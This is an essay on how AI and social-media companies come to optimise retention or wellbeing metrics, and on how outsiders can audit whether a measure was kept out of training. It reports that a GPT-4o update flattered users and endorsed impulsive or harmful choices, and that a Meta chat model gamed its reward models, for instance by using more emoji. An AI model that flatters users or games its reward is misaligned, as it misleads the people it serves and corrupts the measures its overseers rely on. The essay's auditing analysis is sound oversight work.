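A company can intend to keep a wellbeing measure out of training and still drift into optimising it. Managers usually start by watching a score to see how the product is doing. Later they give a team the goal of raising it, and to meet that goal, engineers build the score, or a prediction of it, into training or ranking. Each step seems sensible at the time. The company may also never optimise wellbeing, because it first adopts a target that gives results sooner, such as retention (the share of users who come back).

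### Fast numbers and slow ones

Suppose a developer gives a new version to 100,000 users and compares them with 100,000 who keep the old one. If about half of users come back in a given week, one week of server logs can detect a change of 0.6 percentage points in the return rate. Regret takes another four weeks to measure. If one user in ten discussed a decision with the assistant, and one in ten of those answers the survey, the developer gets 1,000 answers per version and can reliably detect a rise in regret only if it is about four percentage points or more.

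Suppose the new version raises the return rate by one point and regret by two. The gain in retention will almost certainly be statistically significant, but the survey has about a 70 percent chance of finding no significant difference in regret. In that case, people at the launch meeting would weigh a definite gain against a harm that nobody can demonstrate. If the team ran one test after another, it would also see about 50 retention results a year and only ten on regret, so it would learn how to raise retention much faster than how to reduce regret.

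### Effort goes where the bonus is

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed what happens when pay depends on measured performance. In their model, an employer sees only noisy measures of what staff do. A bonus based on those measures encourages effort, but it also makes pay depend partly on luck, so the employer has to compensate staff for that risk.

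In a simple version, each unit of effort e is worth 1 to the company and costs staff e²/2. With a bonus of b per unit of measured output, staff stop when one more unit of effort would cost them as much as it earns, which happens at e = b. If the noise in the measure has variance σ², and r describes how much staff dislike risk, the company and its staff together gain

b − b²/2 − rσ²b²/2,

which is the output minus the costs of effort and risk. This is largest when

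b = 1 / (1 + rσ²).

With r = 0.5, the best bonus is 0.8 for a retention figure with a noise variance of 0.5, and 0.2 for a regret survey with a variance of 8. A company that cares equally about both should therefore pay four times as much for retention as for the survey result, and will get four times as much effort on retention.

The imbalance is worse when the two tasks compete for the same hours. If staff have no preference between the tasks, they will spend all their time on the one with the higher bonus. Raising the survey bonus to match would make pay depend largely on luck and give everyone a reason to game the survey. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer who can't measure an important part of a job may do better to pay no bonus at all, provided people will do some of that work anyway. They give the example of teachers, who may neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking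 if their pay depends on test scores. An AI developer could likewise weaken the rewards for retention and leave the wellbeing measure out of everyone's pay.

Employees also work for promotion, for a successful launch or because they care about users, so few would drop wellbeing entirely. Reinforcement learning is closer to that extreme, because the algorithm changes the weights only in directions that raise the reward.

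### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. For each update, the company tests many small training changes separately and then combines them. This update included changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

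Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made things worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and doesn't work out how much each change contributed. Users' approval also entered training in another way. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that OpenAI trained updates to GPT-4o on users' choices in millions of comparisons between slightly different answers.

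Before the launch, the new model generally did well on OpenAI's tests of maths, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. In a small A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, people seemed to like the new model. That test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, but OpenAI had also added thumbs ratings to the reward used in training. A model that had learned to earn thumbs-ups through flattery would therefore do well on the test.

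OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were studying emotional reliance. The warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some said this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and launched the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) mentions a Reddit user who said ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. By Sunday OpenAI had realised something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began returning users to an earlier version,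 which took about 24 hours.

The two post-mortems offer different remedies. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to change how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". If this means rewarding the model for long-term satisfaction, training may well improve, but OpenAI will no longer be able to use that measure as an audit.

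In the second, OpenAI promises to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B tests look good. It also promises sycophancy tests before release, an opt-in early trial for users, better A/B tests and notes on each update's known limitations. This comes closer to an audit, because the testers' impressions apparently played no part in the reward, and they were the only check that correctly suggested a problem.

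### How retention gained its influence

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In early 2023, the company hired an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, now head of ChatGPT, recalls that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure.

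For the April update, engineers built many candidate versions. OpenAI narrowed them to a handful using tests of intelligence and safety, then tried those on users. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user, but OpenAI gave more weight to the user results.

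The Decoder says this reporting suggests that OpenAI systematically optimised ChatGPT for retention. The employees described selection between candidate models, and their accounts don't show that return rates were part of the reward. Repeated selection can still change a model substantially. If a company picks the best of five candidates by return rate, the winner's rate will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the typical candidate's. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Five such choices would add up to 5.8 standard deviations if every gain carried over to the next update.

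Rolling back HH did not solve the problem either. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said were too sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI could measure those gains, but did not yet have a test to measure sycophancy.

The company did have evidence that heavy use could be a bad sign. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and MIT researchers analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because unhappy people use it more, and Anthropic's study of Claude users found almost no relationship between use and wellbeing. But the OpenAI and MIT finding is still a good reason not to count extra daily visits as a benefit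 to users.

In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that competitive pressure was greater than ever and that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 percent more daily active users by the end of the year. Less than three years earlier, some staff had considered that metric irrelevant.

In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares more about whether users did what they came for than about how long they stayed, and it treats daily, weekly and monthly return as a sign of usefulness. People often do come back because a product is useful, but users who have become dependent on ChatGPT come back too.

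### What OpenAI has measured since

OpenAI has worked hard to measure these problems. In October 2025 it updated ChatGPT's default model with advice from more than 170 mental-health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that replies falling short of the desired behaviour became 65 to 80 percent less common. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that the company checked a sample of real conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users and heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15 percent. Among 800 million weekly users, 0.15 percent would be 1.2 million people.

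Users' attachment also made GPT-4o hard to withdraw. OpenAI tried to retire it in August 2025, restored it for paying subscribers after protests, and finally retired it in February 2026. The company said few people still used it. Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved* reports that officials had also said internally that they found its potential for harm hard to contain. One user told the reporters that the model had talked him out of suicide. Approval of a sycophantic model can therefore reflect real help for some people, which makes a company's ratings harder to interpret.

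In September 2026 OpenAI released an open benchmark, described in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, the benchmark has 1,215 synthetic conversations, slightly more than half of them about non-acute situations. Clinicians wrote the criteria, and GPT-5.6 Sol grades the replies. Diario TI cautions that the scores aren't independent clinical validation, because OpenAI designed the test, chose the grader and published the results. The benchmark is also public, which makes it better as a working measure than as an audit.

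Newer models seem to behave better. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99 percent of replies, up from 86 percent for an earlier model. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, also found improvement when it simulated over 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants from several companies in 2026. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut cases, such as roleplay about suicide. All of these tests measured the quality of replies rather than how users fared afterwards.

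Making a model less flattering may not improve it in other ways. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, briefer and less flattering. Infobae reports that factual errors became more common on all six of OpenAI's measures, and that the MentalHealthBench score fell from 51.73 to 48.68. The new score has a standard error of about 0.97. If the old score was equally uncertain and the errors in the two scores were independent, the fall is about 2.2 standard errors, so it is probably real. The score may have fallen only because shorter replies contain fewer of the things the criteria reward. OpenAI still released the update, so the benchmark informed the launch but did not block it.

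*Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, published by Tom's Guide, reports that Arizona's attorney general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. She alleges that the company concealed features that make ChatGPT extraordinarily agreeable in order to keep people, including minors, on the platform for as long as possible. The improvements in OpenAI's tests don't settle whether her allegation is true.

### Surveys that social media companies built into ranking

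Social media companies had faced the same choices with user surveys. Facebook had a panel of users name the content they found most meaningful, and their answers became training data as part of a change in the company's goal. Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more meaningful social interactions. According to Partnership on AI, Facebook then estimated that related changes to video had reduced time on the site by about 5 percent, or 50 million hours a day. The company was evidently willing to give up some engagement, at least for a while.

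Facebook's ranking system needed a score for every post. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021), a like earned one point, a reaction or plain reshare five, and a significant comment 30. Angry arguments produce plenty of comments, and Facebook's own researchers warned that the new ranking was rewarding outrage and sensationalism, the Journal reports.

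The New York Times' *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (2020) describes a survey in which Facebook asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Engineers trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and the ranking system showed those posts lower down. In a test, people saw fewer of these posts but opened Facebook less often. The company then adopted a milder version, which left more of the posts in place and did not reduce visits. Facebook was now optimising for the survey answers, but only as far as it could without losing visits.

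YouTube also moved from engagement to satisfaction. Between 2012 and 2016, while it was trying to reach a billion hours of viewing a day, it suppressed clickbait even though this reduced engagement at first. According to an account cited by Partnership on AI, viewing recovered within a few months as people looked for more satisfying videos. *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) explains that YouTube asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. A model trained on the answers predicts the ratings of people who didn't respond, and the recommendation system uses these predictions. YouTube keeps some answers out of training, but only to check how well the model predicts ratings.

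In November 2023, Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who later returned as a consultant, testified to a US Senate subcommittee about Instagram's survey of bad experiences. About one in eight respondents aged 13 to 15 reported receiving unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous seven days. Béjar said he had taken the problem to senior executives in 2021 and that they had not acted adequately, which Meta disputed.

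| Survey | What the company did with it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook: most meaningful content | Used it to train the ranking system | Internal warnings about angrier posts, and no public figures on wellbeing |
| Facebook: "bad for the world" | Trained a model to demote such posts | Fewer such posts but fewer visits, so Facebook adopted a milder version |
| YouTube: star ratings | Trained a model that informs recommendations | Unknown effect on viewers' lives |
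| Instagram: bad experiences | Used it as research | Too little action, according to Béjar |

The first three of these cases show that a company can use a survey in its ranking system without publishing any separate evidence that its users are better off. But none of the cases is an experiment on holding measures out, and the companies released little of their data.

### Meta's engaging chat characters

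Meta has since applied a similar process to chatbots, this time with engagement as the declared aim. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators picked the more engaging of two replies. The researchers trained reward models on these choices, then used reinforcement learning to raise the scores those models predicted. Meta tested each release for seven days on randomly assigned users, typically with 10 percent of traffic in each group.

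Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in breadth, which is how regularly people use the characters, and 19.4 percent in depth, which is the average amount of use among people who use them at all. Depth alone can mislead. If half of the users send 10 messages and the other half send 30, the average is 20. A version that drives away all the users who send 10 raises the average to 30, although nobody is sending more. Breadth would fall, so Meta had good reason to report both.

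The exception was version 12. One of Meta's reward models, trained on users' conversations, scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, when the normal range was 50 to 65 percent. Another, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7 percent of the time. With real users, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9 percent. Emoji use had also risen sharply. OpenAI's synthetic experiment showed the same pattern, but here the gold score was real people's engagement.

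Nie and colleagues responded with several safeguards. They aim for a reward-model preference rate of about 60 percent, treat anything above 65 percent as a warning, and look for disagreement between the two models. They keep evaluation conversations separate from training conversations. They also monitor superficial features such as length and emojis. Even after they removed emojis from the reward model's input, the average number per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model being trained copied the style of earlier messages.

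They also decided not to use predictions of users' reactions as a direct reward. People tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, like the goodbyes in Meta's study of love reactions. But they still used the predicted chances of a thumbs-up and of the user continuing the conversation to help select replies for the model to learn from, so both remained training signals in a weaker form.

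These safeguards keep errors in the reward models from reducing engagement, but they don't protect users when engagement itself is bad for them. Nie and colleagues describe a product centred on "entertainment, social connections and well-being", yet none of their evaluation measures involves asking users how their lives are going, and seven days is too short to detect most regrets. Meta already has the main parts of a wellbeing audit, since it assigns users to versions at random and checks the result against something other than the reward model's score. It could survey the same groups four weeks later at little extra cost.

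### Recovery targets in England

A public service can deliberately turn a wellbeing score into a target. NHS Talking Therapies, England's free service for anxiety and depression, has patients fill in questionnaires at nearly every session, usually the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety. A score of at least 10 out of 27 on the PHQ-9, or 8 out of 21 on the GAD-7, counts as a clinical case. A patient who starts at or above either threshold and finishes below both counts as recovered. The national target is for at least half of patients who complete treatment to recover.

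The definition leaves obvious room for gaming. A patient whose depression score falls from 10 to 9 can count as a recovery, while one who improves from 27 to 12 can't. A service can also raise its rate by choosing which patients it treats. Suppose it has 60 patients with mild problems, of whom 60 percent recover, and 40 with severe problems, of whom 30 percent recover. Its recovery rate is 48 percent. If it turns away 20 of the severe cases, the rate rises to 52.5 percent and it meets the target, but six fewer people recover.

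Critics, including some therapists, have alleged that pressure to meet the target distorts both the data and the care, but their accounts can't establish how common this is. The official rate rose from about 45 percent in 2013–14 to 51 percent in 2017–18 and has stayed near 50 percent since. Services may have worked towards the target and then eased off, or they may have reached the limit of what the treatments can do.

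There is better evidence that some of the gain was real. *Transparency about the outcomes of mental health services* (Clark et al., 2018) used public data to compare local services. Recovery rates were higher where patients waited less, missed fewer appointments and had more sessions. These are plausible ways of helping people, and publishing the results lets weaker services copy them. However, the comparison is observational and relies on the same questionnaires as the target. The shared questionnaires matter because, in the research on therapist feedback, the effect on the form used in treatment was more than twice the effect on other measures.

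The NHS has since added targets for "reliable" improvement and recovery. These require a drop too large to be measurement error (at least six points on the PHQ-9), so a fall from 10 to 9 does not count. The new targets make the score harder to game, but a patient who wants to please a therapist can still report a six-point improvement.

### The case for making someone accountable

Managers have a good argument for setting such targets anyway, because people ignore a measure when nobody has to answer for it. OpenAI's experience supports this argument. Its researchers were already working on emotional reliance, but this work had not become part of the launch process. Its tests for misbehaviour such as deception mostly tracked progress and couldn't block a release on their own. By Béjar's account, a survey at Instagram produced alarming results but changed too little. A developer who seals a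 regret survey and makes nobody responsible for the result could easily have the same problem.

A company can make someone accountable for acting on survey results without rewarding anyone for raising the scores. It can give one executive the power to stop a release, require a written response to every bad result, and keep the scores out of that executive's bonus and the product team's. It can also keep its retention goal but apply it only to versions that pass the audit. This should reduce harm even if the survey is noisy, since a team can no longer offset a rise in regret with more daily visits.

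A team whose bonus depends on passing still has almost as much reason to work on the survey score as a team paid for every point, at least when it expects a close result. The executive with the veto may also face pressure to approve a popular version. This is one reason to have someone outside the product organisation hold the survey.

The limit also needs a fixed starting point. If each release may raise regret by up to two percentage points over the previous one, four releases could take it from 10 to 18 percent without any of them failing. The company should compare every release with the same earlier version, or require later releases to make up for earlier increases.

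## Outside custody, and how to check that a measure was held out

Moving the survey out of the product organisation removes one source of pressure, but the people who run it still work for a company that wants to launch. The developer can instead hand the survey to researchers it funds, an independent body or a regulator. This usually makes the results easier to believe, but outsiders have more difficulty reaching users and linking their answers to a version of the assistant.

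| Who holds the measure | Access to users and data | Independence | Privacy | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate internal team | Full | Weak, since the company pays and promotes its members | No data leaves the company | Only with the company's approval |
| Contracted or funded researchers | Whatever the contract allows | Partial, since the company chooses them | Good if they see only totals | Set by the contract |
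| Independent body | Its own volunteers, plus anything the company agrees to share | Strong if its money comes from elsewhere | Needs its own safeguards | Full, for data it collects itself |
| Regulator | Can survey the public, and can demand company data if the law allows | Strong towards the company, though politicians may interfere | Some users won't want the state to hold their answers | Set by law |

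Funding outside researchers doesn't by itself create an audit. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million and drew more than 1,000 applications, which a panel of internal researchers and experts reviewed. OpenAI asked for results, such as datasets and rubrics, that could inform its own safety work. These results may well improve its assistants, but a rubric that OpenAI uses to develop a model is a working measure and can't also serve as an audit of that model.

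An independent body can collect evidence without the company's cooperation, but it can't choose who comes forward. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation that has gathered almost 450 accounts of delusional spirals involving chatbots. Researchers have relied partly on its chat logs, and two preprints analysed nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people. Such evidence can show how a delusion develops over months, but not how common such delusions are or whether a new version of a chatbot causes fewer of them, because only people who suspect harm send in their logs.

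Splitting custody would give an outside body better data without handing over any conversations. The developer assigns users to versions at random and gives each user a random code. Before inviting anyone, it should give the custodian an encrypted list of which codes have which version, so that it can't change the list later. It then sends the survey invitation inside the app, with a link to the custodian's website, which receives only the code. The custodian collects the answers without knowing users' names or versions, and the developer doesn't see the answers. When the survey closes, the developer reveals which codes had which version. The developer could still cheat by not inviting users who had complained, so the custodian needs to check that the invited group resembles the whole user base.

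### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

In spring 2026, Anthropic let groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of how people use Claude. Anthropic says in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* that it believes these are the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May.

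The researchers never saw a conversation. They wrote questions, such as whether the assistant pushes back on the user at any point, and Claude, running on Anthropic's servers, answered them for each conversation. Anthropic's software grouped the answers, dropped groups with too few people, described each remaining group and gave its size. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed.

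The contracts let the researchers publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic. The company could review their work only for users' privacy, its own confidential information, accuracy, and details that might help people break its usage policies. But its staff decided which results the researchers received. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the staff redacted or removed 3.3 percent of Oxford's groups of answers, which covered 3.9 percent of the conversations. They also removed every answer to one of Oxford's questions because they strongly suspected that its wording had produced misleading groups. The staff were probably right, but the researchers couldn't check this against the conversations. Anthropic had also chosen partners it already knew, and it paid for the analysis.

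Oxford's study came closest to measuring wellbeing, because it looked at how people felt while using Claude. Its early results link warmth from Claude with more positive users, and straightforward help with users who seemed satisfied. But Claude inferred these feelings from the text, and the software's published accuracy figures don't cover judgements of users' emotions. Flattery may also make users seem satisfied, for the same reason that it would lead them to press thumbs-up. Nobody asked the users how they felt or followed them over time, so the pilot didn't measure whether Claude had made anyone's life better or worse.

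It did show that outsiders can study usage data without reading private conversations, though the work was slow and expensive. Anthropic's own researchers refine their questions over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't, because each new dataset needed a privacy review, so they tested their questions on a public collection of conversations. Some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's users. A regular audit should have less trouble with this after the first round, since the questions would stay the same.

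### The Better Feeds proposals

Researchers have worked out more detailed outside checks for social media feeds. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by an expert group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, recommends that platforms design feeds for long-term user value. The institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) defines this as value according to people's considered, forward-looking preferences rather than what they click on at the time. Each platform could decide how to measure it. For example, a platform could survey some users, predict how the rest would answer, and use the predictions to rank posts.

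A platform that did this would be optimising its own measure of long-term value, so it would need a different measure as an audit. Moehring and colleagues suggest that public authorities run regular surveys across platforms, which they could do without access to platform data. Regulators in the United Kingdom and Australia already survey people about their experiences online. One suggested topic is regret. In a 2024 poll that the report cites, almost half of Generation Z users regretted the invention of TikTok, X and Snapchat, while far fewer regretted YouTube or Netflix. The question covers more than people's own use, since someone who enjoys TikTok might still wish it didn't exist because of its effect on others.

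A public survey could compare AI assistants in the same way, but could not easily detect the effect of a single release. Mills Rodrigo cites a survey in which 52 percent of Americans used chatbots weekly. If a fifth of them mainly use one assistant, that is about one adult in ten. Detecting a rise in regret from 10 to 14 percent among that assistant's users takes about 1,030 answers before the release and another 1,030 after it. The regulator would therefore have to survey about 9,900 adults each time, even if every user had discussed a decision with the assistant. Without random assignment, something other than the release could also have caused the rise.

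The report's other main check does use random assignment. A platform would keep one group of users on the design from the start of the year for at least 12 months, then publish how they compare with everyone else on retention, survey answers and measures of harm. *Better Feeds* calls this a holdout experiment, but the platform withholds product changes from some users and could still train on the survey answers. For an AI assistant, a comparison this long could reveal slow effects, though some people would have to use an outdated version. Moehring and colleagues would exempt changes meant to prevent immediate harm, such as those that reduce suicidal thoughts, provided the changes don't raise engagement or revenue.

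A platform could make its changes look good by neglecting the old version, for instance by not retraining the models behind it. The report therefore recommends that an independent auditor inspect both versions and the make-up of the two groups. It also recommends that platforms disclose the metrics they use to judge product teams and that an auditor check them, because a company could easily publish one set of targets and pay people according to another. Moehring and colleagues looked at what platforms disclose under EU law and found descriptions of the signals that feeds use, but nothing about how companies judge the feeds or the teams that build them.

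### What current rules require

California's companion-chatbot law, Illinois's AI safety law and the EU AI Act don't require developers to measure how an assistant affects users' wellbeing, or to keep such a measure out of training.

California's SB 243 addresses wellbeing mainly by regulating how operators respond to crises. Under the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), operators need a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm, and from July 2027 they must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number is hard to interpret because it rises both when more users are in crisis and when the operator gets better at noticing them. The law also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which is the closest it comes to a wellbeing measure. But the annual report is limited to referral counts and the operator's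 protocols, so the public won't see what those methods find.

According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill required regular third-party audits with published summaries. The enacted law requires neither. Users injured by a violation can sue, which might reveal internal documents, but only after the harm has occurred.

SB 243 may not apply to every general assistant either. Its definition covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT could fit that definition, although an analysis for the California Legislature contrasts general-use models like ChatGPT with products marketed as companions.

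Illinois requires large AI developers to be audited, but not on user wellbeing. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, goes further than the California and New York laws by making these developers hire an independent auditor every year. In the Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits begin in 2028 and cover how developers manage catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, and that involves weapons, certain crimes committed without human oversight, or a model evading control. That definition would not cover an assistant that left a million people lonelier, or one that persuaded 60 people, in separate conversations, to stop taking their medicine.

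The rules for the auditors would suit a wellbeing audit, though. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Auditors can see unredacted documents, and the developer has to publish the report, with any permitted redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

The EU AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include risks to public health. A developer might use a wellbeing survey to show that it complies, but the Act doesn't require one and wouldn't stop the developer from training on the answers.

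### Evaluators inside the companies

Some companies have promised more access than these laws require. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company laptops and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* traces this arrangement to a pledge Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made on 12 September to bring outside evaluators into the company. OpenAI has promised something similar, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

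METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's permission. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. These terms appear to have taken some negotiation. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, refers to an earlier report that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

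Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks. But bank examiners have legal powers, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it, and AI companies choose their own evaluators. METR says it takes no payment for assessing risks, which helps, though companies give it access and free use of their models.

Users' wellbeing isn't part of METR's announced remit, and customer data are off limits, so METR probably couldn't run a regret survey from inside Anthropic. But Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks evaluators need access to how its models were trained, and anyone checking a held-out measure needs the same access. METR could trace what went into the reward models to confirm that no survey answers were used, without reading the answers. This would add little to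 its work and make it much easier to believe a claim that a survey was held out.

### Five records to ask for

An outsider who wants to check a developer's claim should ask for the following.

1. **A dated plan.** It should name the measure, the number of answers, the pass mark and what happens to a version that fails. Someone outside the company should have held a copy since before the first result and should know how many plans the company has deposited. Otherwise the company could write five plans around five different measures and show only the one that worked. If a harmful version has a 10 percent chance of passing each measure independently, it has a 41 percent chance of passing at least one.
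2. **A log of who saw results, and when.** Programs belong in it as well as people, because a training job or an automated grader can read survey answers too. It should distinguish between someone who learned that a version had failed and someone who read what users wrote.
3. **A list of training signals.** This includes reward models, grader instructions and any filter used to pick example conversations. The developer should also list the measures it used to choose between versions. If exact weights are a trade secret, it can borrow an idea from *Better Feeds* and disclose only which quarter of the ranking each weight falls into. Such a list would have exposed the overlap between the reward and the user test in OpenAI's sycophantic update.
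4. **Results from every version tested.** This includes abandoned versions, since each earlier failure weakens a later pass. The developer should also report how many people it invited and how many answered.
5. **The response to each failure.** An outsider needs to know what the builders learned, what they changed and which measure confirmed the repair.

The records are most useful together. If the log shows that an engineer opened the survey answers a week before designing a repair, the survey was already a working measure when the repaired version passed it. If the developer will release only one record, the list of training signals is probably the most useful, because without it nobody can tell what the measure was held out of.

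All five still come from the developer, and logs don't record informal conversations among staff. METR has proposed that companies let evaluators interview staff in private, which would help. An engineer might mention that the team had been using the survey to choose between versions, even if nobody wrote that down.

### Testing the claim with a new measure

An outsider can wait until a version is final, write a new measure of the same construct, and compare the gain on it with the gain on the supposedly held-out measure. The developer can't have trained on the new measure because it didn't exist yet. Researchers checked school exams against other tests in much the same way. If the developer relies on a survey question about regret, the new measure could be a short interview about what the person decided and how it turned out.

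Some difference is normal, because no two measures capture exactly the same thing. The outsider needs to know how closely the two move together when nobody has trained on either, perhaps from earlier versions or other companies' assistants. Suppose the interview usually improves by 0.6 standard deviations for every 1 on the survey. If a developer reports that its new version improves the survey by 0.20, the interview should improve by about 0.12. Suppose the outsider finds an improvement of only 0.05. With 1,000 interviews per version, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.14, which includes 0.12, so the shortfall could easily be chance. With 4,000, it runs from about 0.01 to 0.09, which excludes 0.12, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

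The outsider also has to assign people to the old and new versions at random. If the developer still offers both, the outsider can recruit volunteers and assign them without the developer's help, but thousands of interviews would be expensive.

A shortfall suggests that the survey overstates the improvement, but it doesn't show why. The developer may have trained on the survey or used it too often to choose between versions. A shortfall can also occur without either, if the update improved something that the survey covers and the interview doesn't.

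Equal gains don't prove that the survey was held out, either. Training on the survey may have made the assistant better, so both measures could rise even though the developer's claim to have held it out is false. Both measures could also share an error, for example if soothing replies change how people remember their decisions. And once the new measure is public, developers can train on it too, so the next check will need a different one.

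### Planting markers in test conversations

When the test conversations are fixed, their author can also check the model for traces of them. Before sharing the test, the author adds a random string to each file, such as 16 characters drawn from the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f. Later, the author gives the model the first eight characters and asks for the rest. The chance of guessing them is about one in 4.3 billion, so a correct answer almost certainly means the model was trained on a copy of the file. If each company receives a different string, the author can tell whose copy it was.

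Developers can remove such strings from their training data, either to keep the test out or to hide that they have left the rest of it in. Ordinary details are harder to remove. The author could write 200 scenarios in two versions that differ only in whether the user's sister is Nora or Clara, toss a coin for each to decide which version to release, and keep the other secret. If the model has never trained on the test, it should assign a higher probability to the released version in about 100 of the 200 cases. If it does so in 120, a result at least that high would occur by chance about 3 times in 1,000. But the author needs to see the probabilities the model assigns to text, which developers don't always make available.

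A positive result shows that the model was trained on the text, but not that the training raised its score or that anyone intended to include the text. The pretraining data may have included a copy from a public website.

A negative result is much weaker evidence, because reinforcement learning usually doesn't train a model to predict the prompts. A model could therefore be trained on the test scenarios thousands of times without memorising a string in them. Markers also won't reveal that a developer paraphrased the scenarios, copied the rubric into a grader's instructions or chose between versions by their test scores.

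An outsider also cannot use markers to find out whether a company trained on survey answers it collected itself. Outside custody protects better in that case, because a company that learns only whether its version passed has no answers to train on. The company could still ask its users the same question and train on their answers, which is another reason to request the list of training signals.
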